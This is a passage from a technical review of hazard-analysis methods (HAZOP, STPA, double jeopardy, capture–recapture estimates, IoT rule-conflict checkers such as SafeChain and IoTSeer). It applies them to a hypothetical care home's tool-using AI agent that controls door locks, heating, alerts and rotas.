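People who use HAZOP on software have to decide what the guide words apply to, because "more flow" has an obvious meaning in a pipe but not in a program. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies them to the conditions in a software design. For example, one robot in the study helps patients stand up, with the precondition that it is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to this precondition describes a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place. Many agent tools have similar unwritten preconditions, such as everyone being indoors before the door locks, and writing them down is probably worth an hour even without a HAZOP.

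*A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* uses guide words on a hospital's emergency pathway only as prompts, because strict analysis needs a well-defined model of the system. Clinical services rarely have such a model, and a care home doesn't either.

Systems that learn from data add another difficulty, because a deviation may come from how they were trained. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes HILLS, a method that runs a separate HAZOP at each of three levels, and applies it to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock.

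The system-level analysis covers the hardware, the user and the flow of data, and works much like an ordinary HAZOP. For example, if no data arrives from the camera, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. One safeguard is a second guidance system that uses sound. The next level covers how people built the model, including how they collected and labelled the images. A deviation here, such as a wrong label, can't damage anything directly, so Qi and colleagues call the result a latent hazard. The innermost level covers the model's own layers, where an unsuitable setting might discard part of the image.

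HILLS gives some of the guide words new meanings. "More" and "less" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting. HILLS also adds five words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). "Wrong" and "incomplete" seem close to "other than" and "part of", but "perturbed" adds something new because it makes the team consider deliberate interference. For the care home's agent, it would lead the team to the forged email from the heating contractor.

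Connecting the levels was harder. Qi and colleagues suggest treating a shared guide word as a clue, so that "no localisation" at one level may explain "no action" at another, but they acknowledge that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a probability network to link causes and threats, with only illustrative numbers. The study covers only the vehicle's perception and doesn't compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP on the same vehicle, so the benefit of the extra levels is unknown.

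A care home could use only some of this. Its agent's language model probably runs on a supplier's computers, so the team couldn't examine the innermost level. HILLS allows the team to stop at a higher level if safeguards there deal with all the hazards, and most of the safeguards in the two tables work at a higher level. For example, rota software can reject a gap between shifts regardless of why the model proposed it.

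### Guide words and tool-using agents

No one seems to have published a HAZOP of an AI agent that uses tools. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) only lists the method among many strategies for systems built on language models. Doshi and colleagues chose STPA for their calendar agent. Language models can fill in HAZOP tables, but in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were semantically valid.

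Some indirect evidence suggests that guide words suit agents. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests agents in 580 scenarios with 81 tools for work such as email, calendars and customer service, and sorts their failures by type. Agents left out a required call, such as a check for clashes before creating an event ("no"). They repeated a call that hadn't worked ("more"), used the wrong tool ("other than"), or cancelled an order before checking whether it was eligible ("before"). The benchmark wasn't designed to test HAZOP, which makes the match more convincing. But these are errors in completing tasks, and most would hurt nobody.

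Guide words can also apply to what a tool returns. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests agents with twelve kinds of fault in tools connected through MCP, including timeouts, stale data and empty results with no error message. An agent should treat an empty result as missing information, not as a negative answer. In the care home, a search for residents in the garden might return nothing because the garden sensor is offline. An agent that takes this to mean the garden is empty would lock the door, even though residents might still be outside.

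*ARGOS* (2026) raises the more basic objection that hazard analysis from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", fails for robots that take open-ended instructions, because the instructions create both the behaviour and its risk. This is a serious problem for a tool like "send email", whose intended use depends on what the user wants that day. It is less serious for a door lock, because the lock has only two states whatever anyone asks the agent to do, and the home can specify in advance when each is acceptable. A HAZOP of the locks, heating and rota is therefore likely to be more useful than one of the mailbox.

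### Double jeopardy

On many HAZOP teams, someone eventually objects that a scenario needs two things to go wrong at once. The usual term for this is *double jeopardy*, and by convention the team sets the scenario aside.

*Przeoczone zagrozenie* (2025), an article from Poland's technical inspectorate, Urząd Dozoru Technicznego, traces the convention to the design of pressure-relief valves. In 1997 the American Petroleum Institute advised engineers not to assume that two independent causes of excess pressure would occur together. Its 2014 standard named this principle "double jeopardy". That year the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, defined the term as two independent initiating events, or other revealed failures, occurring at the same time.

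There is a good reason for the convention. Without some limit, a team could combine failures forever, and protecting against the most extreme combinations might be impossible. Urząd Dozoru Technicznego gives the example of a tank with two high-pressure supplies, each with its own pressure reducer. Each reducer fails about once in ten years, so both fail in the same year about once in a hundred years, which is too often to ignore. But if an alarm reveals the first failure and staff make the system safe within four hours, the second reducer has to fail in those four hours for both to be out at once. The chance of that is about nine in a million per year, so a relief valve sized for one failure is reasonable.

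Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* reports another argument for the convention, that measures against each single failure also make the two failures less likely to happen together. This is true, but the measures may do nothing about a shared cause, and the team may never have introduced them if each failure looked mild by itself.

All of this depends on the two failures being independent and on someone noticing the first. The failures are no longer independent if one controller operates both valves, because a single fault then opens both. Process Improvement Institute, a safety consultancy, describes how aircraft used to lose several engines on one flight because the same mechanic had worked on all of them that day and repeated a mistake. The US aviation regulator responded by requiring airlines to stagger the maintenance.

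An agent with several tools is much like that mechanic. Under the American Petroleum Institute's test, two causes are independent if they have no process, mechanical or electrical links. The garden door and the list of people who receive alerts would pass. Urząd Dozoru Technicznego says that teams should count procedural links too. If an operator skips a procedural step that opens several valves, that is one initiating event, however many valves stay shut. The same reasoning applies to an agent that controls the door and the alerts, since one wrong belief can affect how it uses both.

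Suppose the door locks late on one night in 1,000, and the alerts go to the wrong people on one night in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance of both on the same night is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

or about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that one late locking in ten happens because the agent has decided, wrongly, that it is only nine o'clock. On those nights it also leaves the alerts with the day shift. The chance becomes

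1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

or about once in 27 years. Neither deviation has become more common, but the pair is a hundred times more likely. Across a thousand homes with the same agent, it would happen about once every ten nights. The figure of one in ten is invented, and a real team would rarely know it. But the team would need good reason to think it was close to one in a thousand before setting the pair aside.

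The rule does not hold for failures that nobody notices, even when their causes are unrelated. If the agent mutes an alarm on one night in 1,000 and each mute lasts thirty nights, the alarm is off about 3% of the time. A second deviation that happens on one night in 1,000 will then coincide with a muted alarm about once in 33,000 nights, compared with once in a million if each mute lasted one night.

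Teams also apply the convention to cases it was never meant to cover. According to Process Improvement Institute, a deviation combined with a failed safeguard is not double jeopardy, even though two things must go wrong. A case study on H2tools, a hydrogen safety website, describes a plant whose team had for years discarded any scenario that required several failures, and no auditor or government inspector had objected. The case study notes that the Bhopal disaster involved up to seven failures. Process Improvement Institute describes an explosion in which two separate human errors occurred during one startup. The earlier analysis had treated that pair of errors as not credible, so the relief valve was too small for it, and someone had left a temperature interlock in bypass.

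### Choosing which pairs to review

The two care home tables together have 15 rows, which makes 105 pairs. With all five tools there might be 40 rows and 780 pairs, more than most teams would discuss properly. But the tables already contain most of the information needed to choose which pairs to discuss.

The safeguard column can help the team find pairs in which one deviation disables the protection against another. Three of the door's safeguards, those for "no", "part of" and "late", work by alerting the handsets. Three rows of the rota table ("less", "part of" and "after") leave nobody able to respond to a handset. Matching each safeguard with each row gives nine pairs. The team can then check whether the two deviations in each pair overlap in time, because failures that begin at different times can still do harm together. The gap in the "less" row comes at six in the morning and the door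 alerts come at around ten at night, so three pairs drop out and six remain.

The team should also check whether any deviations share a cause. The rota table doesn't list a reason for the agent switching the alerts an hour late, but a slow clock would cause that, and it also caused the door to lock late. That pair is among the six, and it should go to the top of the list because one fault would produce both deviations. The timer in the lock would detect the unlocked door at a quarter past ten and send its alert to people who had gone home. The resulting constraint is that the alert for an unlocked door must also sound inside the building, by a route that the agent cannot change.

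Any deviation that could go unnoticed for days is worth comparing with every other row, because a second deviation has more time to occur before anyone notices the first. If two deviations together could kill someone, the team may want to examine the pair even when their causes look independent. Urząd Dozoru Technicznego leaves that choice to the plant's owner.

Other methods find pairs by following a deviation forward. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* adapts HAZOP for a driverless bus by tracing each deviation into the modules that receive the affected output, to see whether they correct it or pass it on. The 2016 HAZOP standard also expects teams to follow causes and consequences across the system, though it warns that they may not cover everything in a highly interlinked one.

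Sorting by cause works only for causes the team has thought of. The team can easily imagine a slow clock, but will find it much harder to predict from a table that a manager's request for quieter nights will lead the agent to shorten a shift and redirect the alerts in the same minute.

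## How many hazards these analyses find and miss

A team that finishes an STPA or a HAZOP has a list of hazards but can't tell from it how many they missed. Counting those would require a complete list, which nobody has for a real system. Researchers have instead compared methods with each other or with an expert's answer, and there are two ways to estimate how many hazards a search has missed.

### Trials with human analysts

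Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and works out what each failure would do. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one bad event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

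The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, divided into three groups of seven. Most had little experience of safety analysis. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to use it, and then merged their individual results into one list of safety requirements for the software.

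| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. The extra time conflicts with the *STPA Handbook*, which describes the method as "much less costly in terms of time and resources" than traditional ones, although experienced analysts may well be faster than students. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with a longer session.

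The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", gives each method's share of the requirements the groups reported, not of all the requirements there were to find. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement, or a requirement found by two methods counted twice in the total. The figures therefore rank the methods by how many requirements they produced, based on three lists per method, and don't show how many requirements no group found.

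Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that the people who had compared STPA with methods like FMEA had often helped to develop STPA. In one such comparison, the STPA team found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were in neither of two official analyses. Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA, and another then used FMEA on it without looking at the earlier results.

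STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, and 13 were common to both. The two analyses took about the same time, according to an estimate made afterwards. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA ranked the hazards by severity, likelihood and how hard they would be to detect. The types of hazard did not differ much. Neither analyst found any hazards that involved human error, and Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system has too little human input for such errors to matter. But a driver who brakes during automatic braking switches the system off for that incident, so both analysts probably missed something.

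Each analyst missed at least eight hazards that the other found. This is a good reason to do two analyses, but not necessarily to use two methods, because two people using STPA might have differed just as much.

Other trials are no larger. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia tried two kinds of fault tree, and the number of correct solutions did not differ significantly between them. A trial of that size can detect only a large difference. None of these three studies included HAZOP, so the care home can't use them to choose between STPA and HAZOP.

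### STPA at Google

Google has tried STPA on software it already runs. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. If Google had known about these defects in advance, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*).

Google describes one outage in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), an article for USENIX, a computing association. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less. In 2021 this program received a figure for one critical service that was much too low, and it calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. The cut was delayed by several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody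 was notified, and the cut caused a significant outage. The engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to the figures it received. The safety requirement from the analysis is that the program must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs.

Google reports that later analyses each took weeks of engineering time and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. This evidence from real systems is encouraging, but it has no comparison group, such as similar systems that engineers reviewed in the usual way. The figure of four incidents is also a judgement made in hindsight, when the cause of an outage is easier to recognise in an analysis.

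The method is also hard to learn. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that a two-day course on drawing control structures was too short for participants to become skilled at drawing them. Most people who attended a later three-day workshop on the whole method enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. A care home would probably need outside help, though not necessarily for long. In MIT PSAS's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and the owner of a staff training programme analysed the programme in about 50 hours in total. They considered the result accurate but not exhaustive.

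### Language models as analysts

A language model can write a hazard worksheet in minutes for very little money, so a team could easily get several extra worksheets, but judging whether they are any good is harder.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on one plant diagram and found only 19% to 37% of their HAZOP scenarios valid. Yet all four models had F1 scores above 86% when their worksheets were compared with one prepared by experts. (An F1 score combines how much of the output matches the reference with how much of the reference the output covers.) So a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's and still consist mostly of invalid scenarios. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but at those rates no more than 13 would be valid. The safeguards the models proposed were also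 heavily weighted towards procedures. In the care home, that would mean telling staff to check the garden door instead of fitting a timer to its lock.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control structure of an aircraft braking system and a list of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. The task had no reference answer. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 scenarios correct and useful.

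The result for scenarios is too favorable because the list of hazards included examples from other systems. Of the scenarios, 22 were about those systems, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The judges marked all 22 correct and useful, which leaves only 27 useful scenarios for the aircraft. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the example comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which is public, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. Marking the model's output also doesn't show what it left out.

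A smaller test in the same study did have a reference answer. For 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss from the handbook, GPT-4o had to decide whether the hazard could lead to the loss. It found every link that the handbook lists and added some others, which counted as errors. Scoring against an expert's answer this way penalizes a model for correct links that the expert missed, which happened at least once here. The handbook did not link exposing a bystander to radiation with physical injury to a bystander, but GPT-4o did.

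Many researchers rely on expert opinion instead. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used a series of prompts with worked examples to analyse a portable water production system, and system experts reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, also relied on experts because few industrial worksheets are available for comparison. Their system produced about 200 rows in 20 minutes. At three minutes per row, a team would need ten hours to check them, which moves much of the work from writing to checking.

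Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* recommends that an engineer correct the model's description of the system before the model proposes any hazards. This recommendation is reasonable because an error in the description could affect every hazard that follows, but it is not a test result.

These error rates are for GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. They probably don't apply to current models, which have improved a lot since then, but the scoring problems would be the same for any model.

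### Estimating what two teams missed

An evaluator with two independent lists of hazards can estimate how many hazards are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards in the care home, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the hazards in the home, then its 24 hazards are 40% of the total, and the total is

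30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, so they missed about 18 of the estimated 60. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the usual 95% range for the total is about 42 to 75, so the teams might have missed anywhere from almost none to just over 30.

A more serious problem is that some hazards are easy for everyone. Suppose ten of the 12 shared hazards are obvious, such as a resident walking out through an unlocked door. Any team would list them, so they show nothing about how well these teams find the others. Without them, the lists have 20 and 14 hazards with two in common, and the estimate for the rest is

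20 × 14 / 2 = 140.

Adding back the ten obvious hazards gives an estimated total of 150, of which the teams missed 108, not 18 as first estimated. The new estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two shared hazards, but the original estimate of missed hazards was clearly too low. Easy hazards increase the overlap between the teams' findings, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

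The estimate can also be too high if the two teams look in different places. For example, a team of electricians and a team of nurses may find few of the same hazards, and the estimate will then include many missed hazards that don't exist.

The result also depends on when two hazards count as the same one. Sulaman and colleagues report 22 hazards from STPA and 21 from FMEA, with 13 found by both. These totals give an estimate of about 36 hazards, of which the analysts found 30 and missed five or six. But two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. If each of those FMEA pairs counts as one hazard, FMEA has 19, of which 11 are shared, and the estimate rises to 38, with eight missed.

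A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is a poor reason to stop.

### Covering every pair or triple

Software testers often measure completeness by *combinatorial coverage*, the share of possible combinations of two or three settings that appear in at least one test. The table shows four tests for three features of a night in the care home.

| Test | Garden door | Alerts go to | Care workers |
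|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlocked | Handsets | Two |
| 2 | Unlocked | Contractor's mailbox | One |
| 3 | Locked | Handsets | One |
| 4 | Locked | Contractor's mailbox | Two |

All four combinations appear for any two columns, so these tests cover every pair, but they cover only four of the eight triples. One missing triple is a locked door, alerts going to the mailbox, and one care worker on duty. A resident in the garden that night can't get back in, nobody receives the alert, and the only worker may be too busy to notice that she is missing. The constraint is that the agent must not lock the garden door unless alerts are reaching someone in the building.

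Covering every combination of two or three settings takes fewer tests than trying every combination of all of them, and the difference grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every combination of any two settings, and 13 cover every combination of any three.

Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied past software failures to find out how many factors had to combine to cause each one. In medical devices, a single factor caused about two-thirds of the failures, and one or two factors accounted for about 97%. Failures in browser and server software more often involved larger combinations, but no failure in the systems they studied required more than six factors. These results strongly support testing pairs and triples before larger combinations.

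The NIST data is weaker evidence about agents. It came from failures that somebody had noticed and reported, and a fault that appears only when eight factors combine could remain in a program for years without anyone seeing it. In those failures, software did something wrong, whereas many of the care home's hazards arise when everything works as designed. Ordinary pair and triple coverage also ignores the order of events, and an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time. The evaluator still has to choose the settings and decide what counts as a bad result.

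None of these measures can count a hazard that nobody has imagined. One example is the anti-theft device that disabled rental cars on ferries. Two teams working far from the coast might each have listed the same 20 hazards without thinking of a ferry. The capture–recapture estimate would then be 20 × 20 / 20 = 20 hazards in total, implying that the teams had missed none. Testers who covered every pair of settings would have tried a moving car with its engine off, seen the device disable it, and recorded a pass because the device was designed to do that.

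## Computer searches for harmful interactions between household devices

Most home automation runs on short rules of the form "if this happens, do that". One rule might turn on the hall light when a sensor detects motion, and another might start the heating at six. People write these rules one at a time, often months apart, and each usually does what its author wanted. Because the rules are fixed text, a program can read them all and work out which ones could set each other off. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) lists at least ten names that researchers have used for these interactions, including "feature interaction", "interference threat" and "attack chain".

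### Software links and physical channels

Some rules affect each other through a *software link*, meaning that both name the same device. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one rule that turns on the lights when there is smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Together they could trap people in a fire, so no rule should be able to lock a door while the smoke alarm is sounding. A program can find this link easily because both rules name the lights.

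Other rules affect each other through a *physical channel*, a quantity such as temperature, motion or sound through which one device affects another's sensor. For example, one rule might turn on a heater, and another might open a window when the room gets warm. The text of the rules does not show this connection, because neither rule mentions the other's device. The draught from the care home's propped-open garden door, which the STPA diagram could not show, also travels through a physical channel.

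### Checking chains of rules

*SafeChain* (Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao, 2019) describes a tool that searches for software links. It represents the home as a *finite state machine*, in which each state is a set of values for all the devices and sensors, and each rule moves the home from one state to another. The user supplies a policy, such as "the front door must never be unlocked while the camera is off". A *model checker* then explores every state the machine can reach, looking for one that breaks the policy. SafeChain lets any device that an attacker could control take any value at any time.

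In one example, the outside light and the camera turn on when the resident's car is near home, the door unlocks when the camera turns on, and the camera turns off when the light does. An attacker who controls only the car's location sensor and the light can falsely report that the car is near home, which unlocks the door, and then turn off the light, which stops the camera recording. To prevent this, the camera must stay on until the door is locked, even if the light turns off.

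Hsu and colleagues encoded 4,161 rules for devices on IFTTT, a popular automation service. The devices and sensors have about 2⁶⁵⁰ possible states, a number with 196 digits. Their tool, SafeChain, avoids checking most of these states separately by merging values that have the same effect. If the only temperatures in the rules are 25, 28 and 32 degrees, the eleven temperatures from 23 to 33 become four groups. SafeChain also leaves out any device that cannot affect the policy being checked, so a check on the front door can ignore the television. With these shortcuts, it checked 300 rules in under a second. Without them, the same check could take more than 15 minutes.

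To test SafeChain, Hsu and colleagues hid artificial chains of two to eight rules among 50 others. SafeChain found the chain in all 1,000 trials and raised no false alarms in 1,000 trials with broken chains. But these tests assumed an accurate model of the home, and they acknowledge that the tool can miss cases like the heater and the window, because no rule states that heaters warm rooms.

### How IoTSeer models a house

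Ozmen and colleagues built IoTSeer, a tool for finding physical channels. It first extracts the sensor events that trigger each app, the commands the app sends and any conditions from the app's code. An app can be a small program or a single rule. For example, if an app opens the window when the temperature rises above 80°F and the air conditioner is off, the event is the temperature rising above 80°F, the command is to open the window, and the condition is that the air conditioner is off.

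It then models the physical effects of each command, with a separate model for each quantity the command might change. For a heater, the model uses the heat diffusion equation,

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²,

where *T* is the temperature, *t* is time, *x* is the distance from the heater and α describes how quickly heat spreads. Each sensor has a simpler model with a threshold, below which it doesn't respond.

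The next step joins the models. IoTSeer links each command to the sensors it affects, and each sensor to the commands it can trigger. If several devices affect one sensor, it combines their effects. Temperature changes simply add up, but sound levels are logarithmic, so devices with levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on have a joint level of

L = 10 log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + …).

If the sound from each of three machines reaches a sensor at 60 decibels, the combined level is about 64.8 decibels. All three machines together would trigger a sensor with a threshold of 64 decibels, but any two would not, so an evaluator who tested only pairs would miss the interaction.

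The joined model still describes a generic house. To fit it to a real one, IoTSeer turns on one device at a time, records the readings from all the sensors, and adjusts the device's strength in the model until the simulated readings match the real ones. It drops any channel whose effect it can't distinguish from background noise, and estimates distances from the strength of wireless signals. This took Ozmen and colleagues about 30 minutes per device, or seven hours for the house. A care home whose old radiators take four hours to warm a room would need longer. After 30 minutes the radiators' effect might still look like noise, and IoTSeer would drop the channel that matters most. Testing thirty radiators one at a time, for four hours each, would take 120 hours.

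### Searching for a violation

IoTSeer also needs policies that define what counts as a violation. Some concern only the state of the devices, for example that windows must be closed while everyone is out. Others depend on a rule's purpose. If a rule turns on the air conditioner when the room is hot, heat from the oven is an acceptable trigger. But if a rule unlocks a door when a sensor detects motion, its purpose is to let a person in, so it is a violation if a machine triggers it. IoTSeer labels each rule's purpose automatically, and the user can correct the labels.

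Temperature and time vary continuously, so the model has infinitely many states and a model checker can't explore them all. IoTSeer instead uses *falsification*, a search for one counterexample to a policy. It picks a starting time for each app, simulates the house, and scores how close the run came to breaking the policy. The score is positive if the policy held and negative if the run broke it. An optimiser then tries other starting times to find a lower score.

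In the care home, the policy might be that the bedroom beside the garden door stays at 18 degrees or above. The score for one night is then

score = lowest value of (T − 18) during the night.

The search varies the times at which the agent unlocks the garden door for a delivery and turns down the bedroom radiator. If the two actions are three hours apart, the room might cool only to 20.5 degrees, for a score of 2.5. If they are one hour apart, the score might be 0.6. If they happen together and the room cools to 17.7 degrees, the score is −0.3 and the search has found a violation. The constraint is that the agent must not turn down that radiator on a cold night while the garden door is unlocked.

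Falsification can prove that the model breaks a policy, but positive scores in every run don't prove that the model is safe. Ozmen and colleagues stop each search after 100 runs, which leaves infinitely many combinations of times untested, and one that breaks the policy may lie in a narrow range that the optimiser never tried. The safety of the house is even less certain, because the runs test only the model.

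### The robot vacuum and the patio door

Ozmen and colleagues tried IoTSeer in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 popular apps. IoTSeer found 16 violations, and the researchers reproduced all of them with the real devices.

| Cause | Sensor | Result | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Motion | The door unlocks; the heater, lights and television come on; the resident gets a call | 5 |
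| Waste disposal unit | Sound | The lights and television come on; the resident gets a call | 3 |
| Television | Sound | The lights come on; the resident gets a call | 2 |
| Air conditioner, washer and dryer together | Sound | The lights and television come on; the resident gets a call | 3 |
| Light bulb and television together | Light | The lights go off | 1 |
| Air conditioner | Temperature | A light comes on while the household is asleep | 1 |
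| Robot vacuum, then heater | Motion, then temperature | A light comes on while everyone is out | 1 |

The most serious violation begins when the resident leaves and sets the home to "away", which starts the vacuum. The motion sensor can't distinguish a vacuum from a person, so it triggers the app that unlocks the patio door for someone coming home. The house is now empty and unlocked, although every device and app has worked as designed.

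One fix is to block the unlocking app while the vacuum runs. Conditions like this prevented 14 of the 16 violations, but with this one, a resident who came home during the cleaning would find the door locked. Moving the devices apart prevented all 16. For the care home, a better constraint is that motion alone must never unlock a door.

According to Ozmen and colleagues, the earlier tool iRuler would have found none of the 16 violations, and two others, IoTMon and IoTSafe, would have found two each. IoTMon would also have raised 18 false alarms, because it connects devices by the meaning of their descriptions. For example, it would connect an oven with a temperature sensor, although this oven did not warm the sensor enough to trigger anything. The comparison favours IoTSeer, however, because 14 of the violations break policies about intended effects, a type of policy that Ozmen and colleagues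 introduced and the earlier tools lacked.

Reproducing the violations shows that IoTSeer raised no false alarms in this house, but doesn't show how many it missed. A slower search, which tried starting times at ten-minute intervals, found the same 16 violations. Both searches used the same model, so they would both miss any interaction through a channel the model leaves out, such as vibration.

The results also depend on where the devices are. When Ozmen and colleagues moved the television and two sensors, three of the channels behind the earlier violations disappeared and two new ones appeared. IoTSeer identified these changes correctly, but it would have missed the change involving the washing machine if its estimate of the distance had been off by more than 20%, and its distance estimates in that house were off by 22.8% on average.

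### Cheaper ways to find physical effects

Measuring every device is slow, so other researchers have tried to get the same information from descriptions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services*, asked GPT-4 which physical quantities each of 60 apps affects. It was right for 93.3% of the apps, but for only 83.3% when the test included the effects of doors and windows. It was weak on side effects, such as an air conditioner making noise and drying the air.

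Comparing all the apps in pairs then produced 99 possible interactions. Nobody tested these in a house or ranked them by severity, so some are probably harmless. The method also ignores amounts, so it can't determine whether a heater that stops at 20 degrees would ever trigger a window set to open at 25.

In *SHACR*, Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026) show how much a checker can miss without physical information. They collected 203 rules for 70 simulated apartments, and 88 of the rules conflicted with another. In 50 of these, the conflict arose through the environment or the wiring. For example, one rule turns off a smart plug at night to save energy, but the plug powers the security camera. Two older checkers that read only the rules found none of these 50.

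Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, found 42 of the 88 conflicting rules from the text alone. It found 70 when it also had a graph of which devices affect which others, and 79, with no false alarms, after seeing seven worked examples. Marghalani and colleagues warn that the false-alarm rate of zero is probably too optimistic, because the examples closely matched the patterns in the test. A newer model might well guess more of the physical effects, but it couldn't learn from the rules which plug powers the camera.

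The older checkers also raised 14 false alarms about pairs of rules that only look contradictory. In one pair, a rule locks the door when everyone is out and another unlocks it if there is smoke. The care home's fire alarm overrides the locks in the same way, and deleting that override to remove the conflict would create a hazard.

### Simulated residents

The tools above mostly leave out what residents do, such as opening windows and switching off heaters. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) added simulated residents to *fuzzing*, which tests a system by running it with many varied inputs and watching for failures. They simulated one room with seven devices, using real outdoor weather from 2018 to 2023. Every half hour, a language model received the time, temperature, humidity and state of the devices, and chose new settings as a resident might. Software checked ten policies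 every minute.

Without a simulated resident, only four of the ten policies were violated, all of them about temperature or humidity. Adding a resident made violations of all ten more common. The policies most at risk were keeping the temperature and humidity within range and closing the window when everyone is out.

This suggests that a home can follow its policies only while residents leave the devices alone, which seems plausible. But Li and colleagues did not compare the simulated residents with real ones, and some of the odd behaviour may have been model error. The study may therefore tell us less about residents than about how a weak language model controls heating. They used Vicuna and Llama 2, both small models from 2023, and gave them a sample answer that contradicts itself, treating the room as being at 0 degrees when it discusses the heater and at 16 when it discusses the air conditioner.

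### From fixed rules to an agent

SafeChain and IoTSeer can search a home because its rules determine what happens next. The care home agent's instructions don't determine what it will do when a sensor alert and an email from a relative arrive while it is halfway through changing the rota, and it may respond differently to the same situation the next night. A search that covers everything the agent might do therefore has to treat every permitted command as possible at every moment. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this by modelling the agent as any controller that chooses from a fixed list of types of tool call, and listing which types are allowed in each state. Handing control to a person is always one of the options.

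This makes the search much larger. Suppose each of the care home's five tools has four settings, and every ten minutes the agent either gives one of the 20 possible commands or does nothing. There are then 21⁶, or about 86 million, possible sequences in an hour, and 21⁶⁰, a number with 80 digits, in a ten-hour night. Fixed rules would produce only one sequence of commands for each way the night could unfold.

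But many sequences end with the tools in the same settings, and there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of settings, which a model checker could go through in moments. That is enough for a policy that depends only on the current settings, such as not locking the garden door while alerts go to the contractor's mailbox. But the temperature of a bedroom depends on what its radiator has done for the past four hours, so to check heating the search has to sample sequences, as IoTSeer does. With an agent, it will miss a larger share of them.

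False alarms are probably a bigger problem than the size of the search. If one of the four heating settings is "off", 256 of the 1,024 combinations leave the bedrooms unheated, and on a freezing night the search would list them all. Hsu and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls every device "succeeds immediately", and an unrestricted agent has the same power. The alarms are correct because the agent could turn the heating off, but they don't show whether it ever would, and they would make less obvious findings like the draught harder to notice. IoTSeer's labels would help less here, because they depend on the purpose of each rule and an agent can use one tool for many purposes.

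The search becomes more useful if the home restricts the agent first. Software outside the agent could block it from turning off an occupied bedroom's radiator on a freezing night, and could let it unlock the garden door only for deliveries. Adding these restrictions to the model removes the obvious cases from the search results. The search can still find the draught, because a driver may prop the door open and let the bedroom get cold even when the agent obeys both restrictions. The home also needs to require that the door alert the care workers if it stands open for more than a few minutes.

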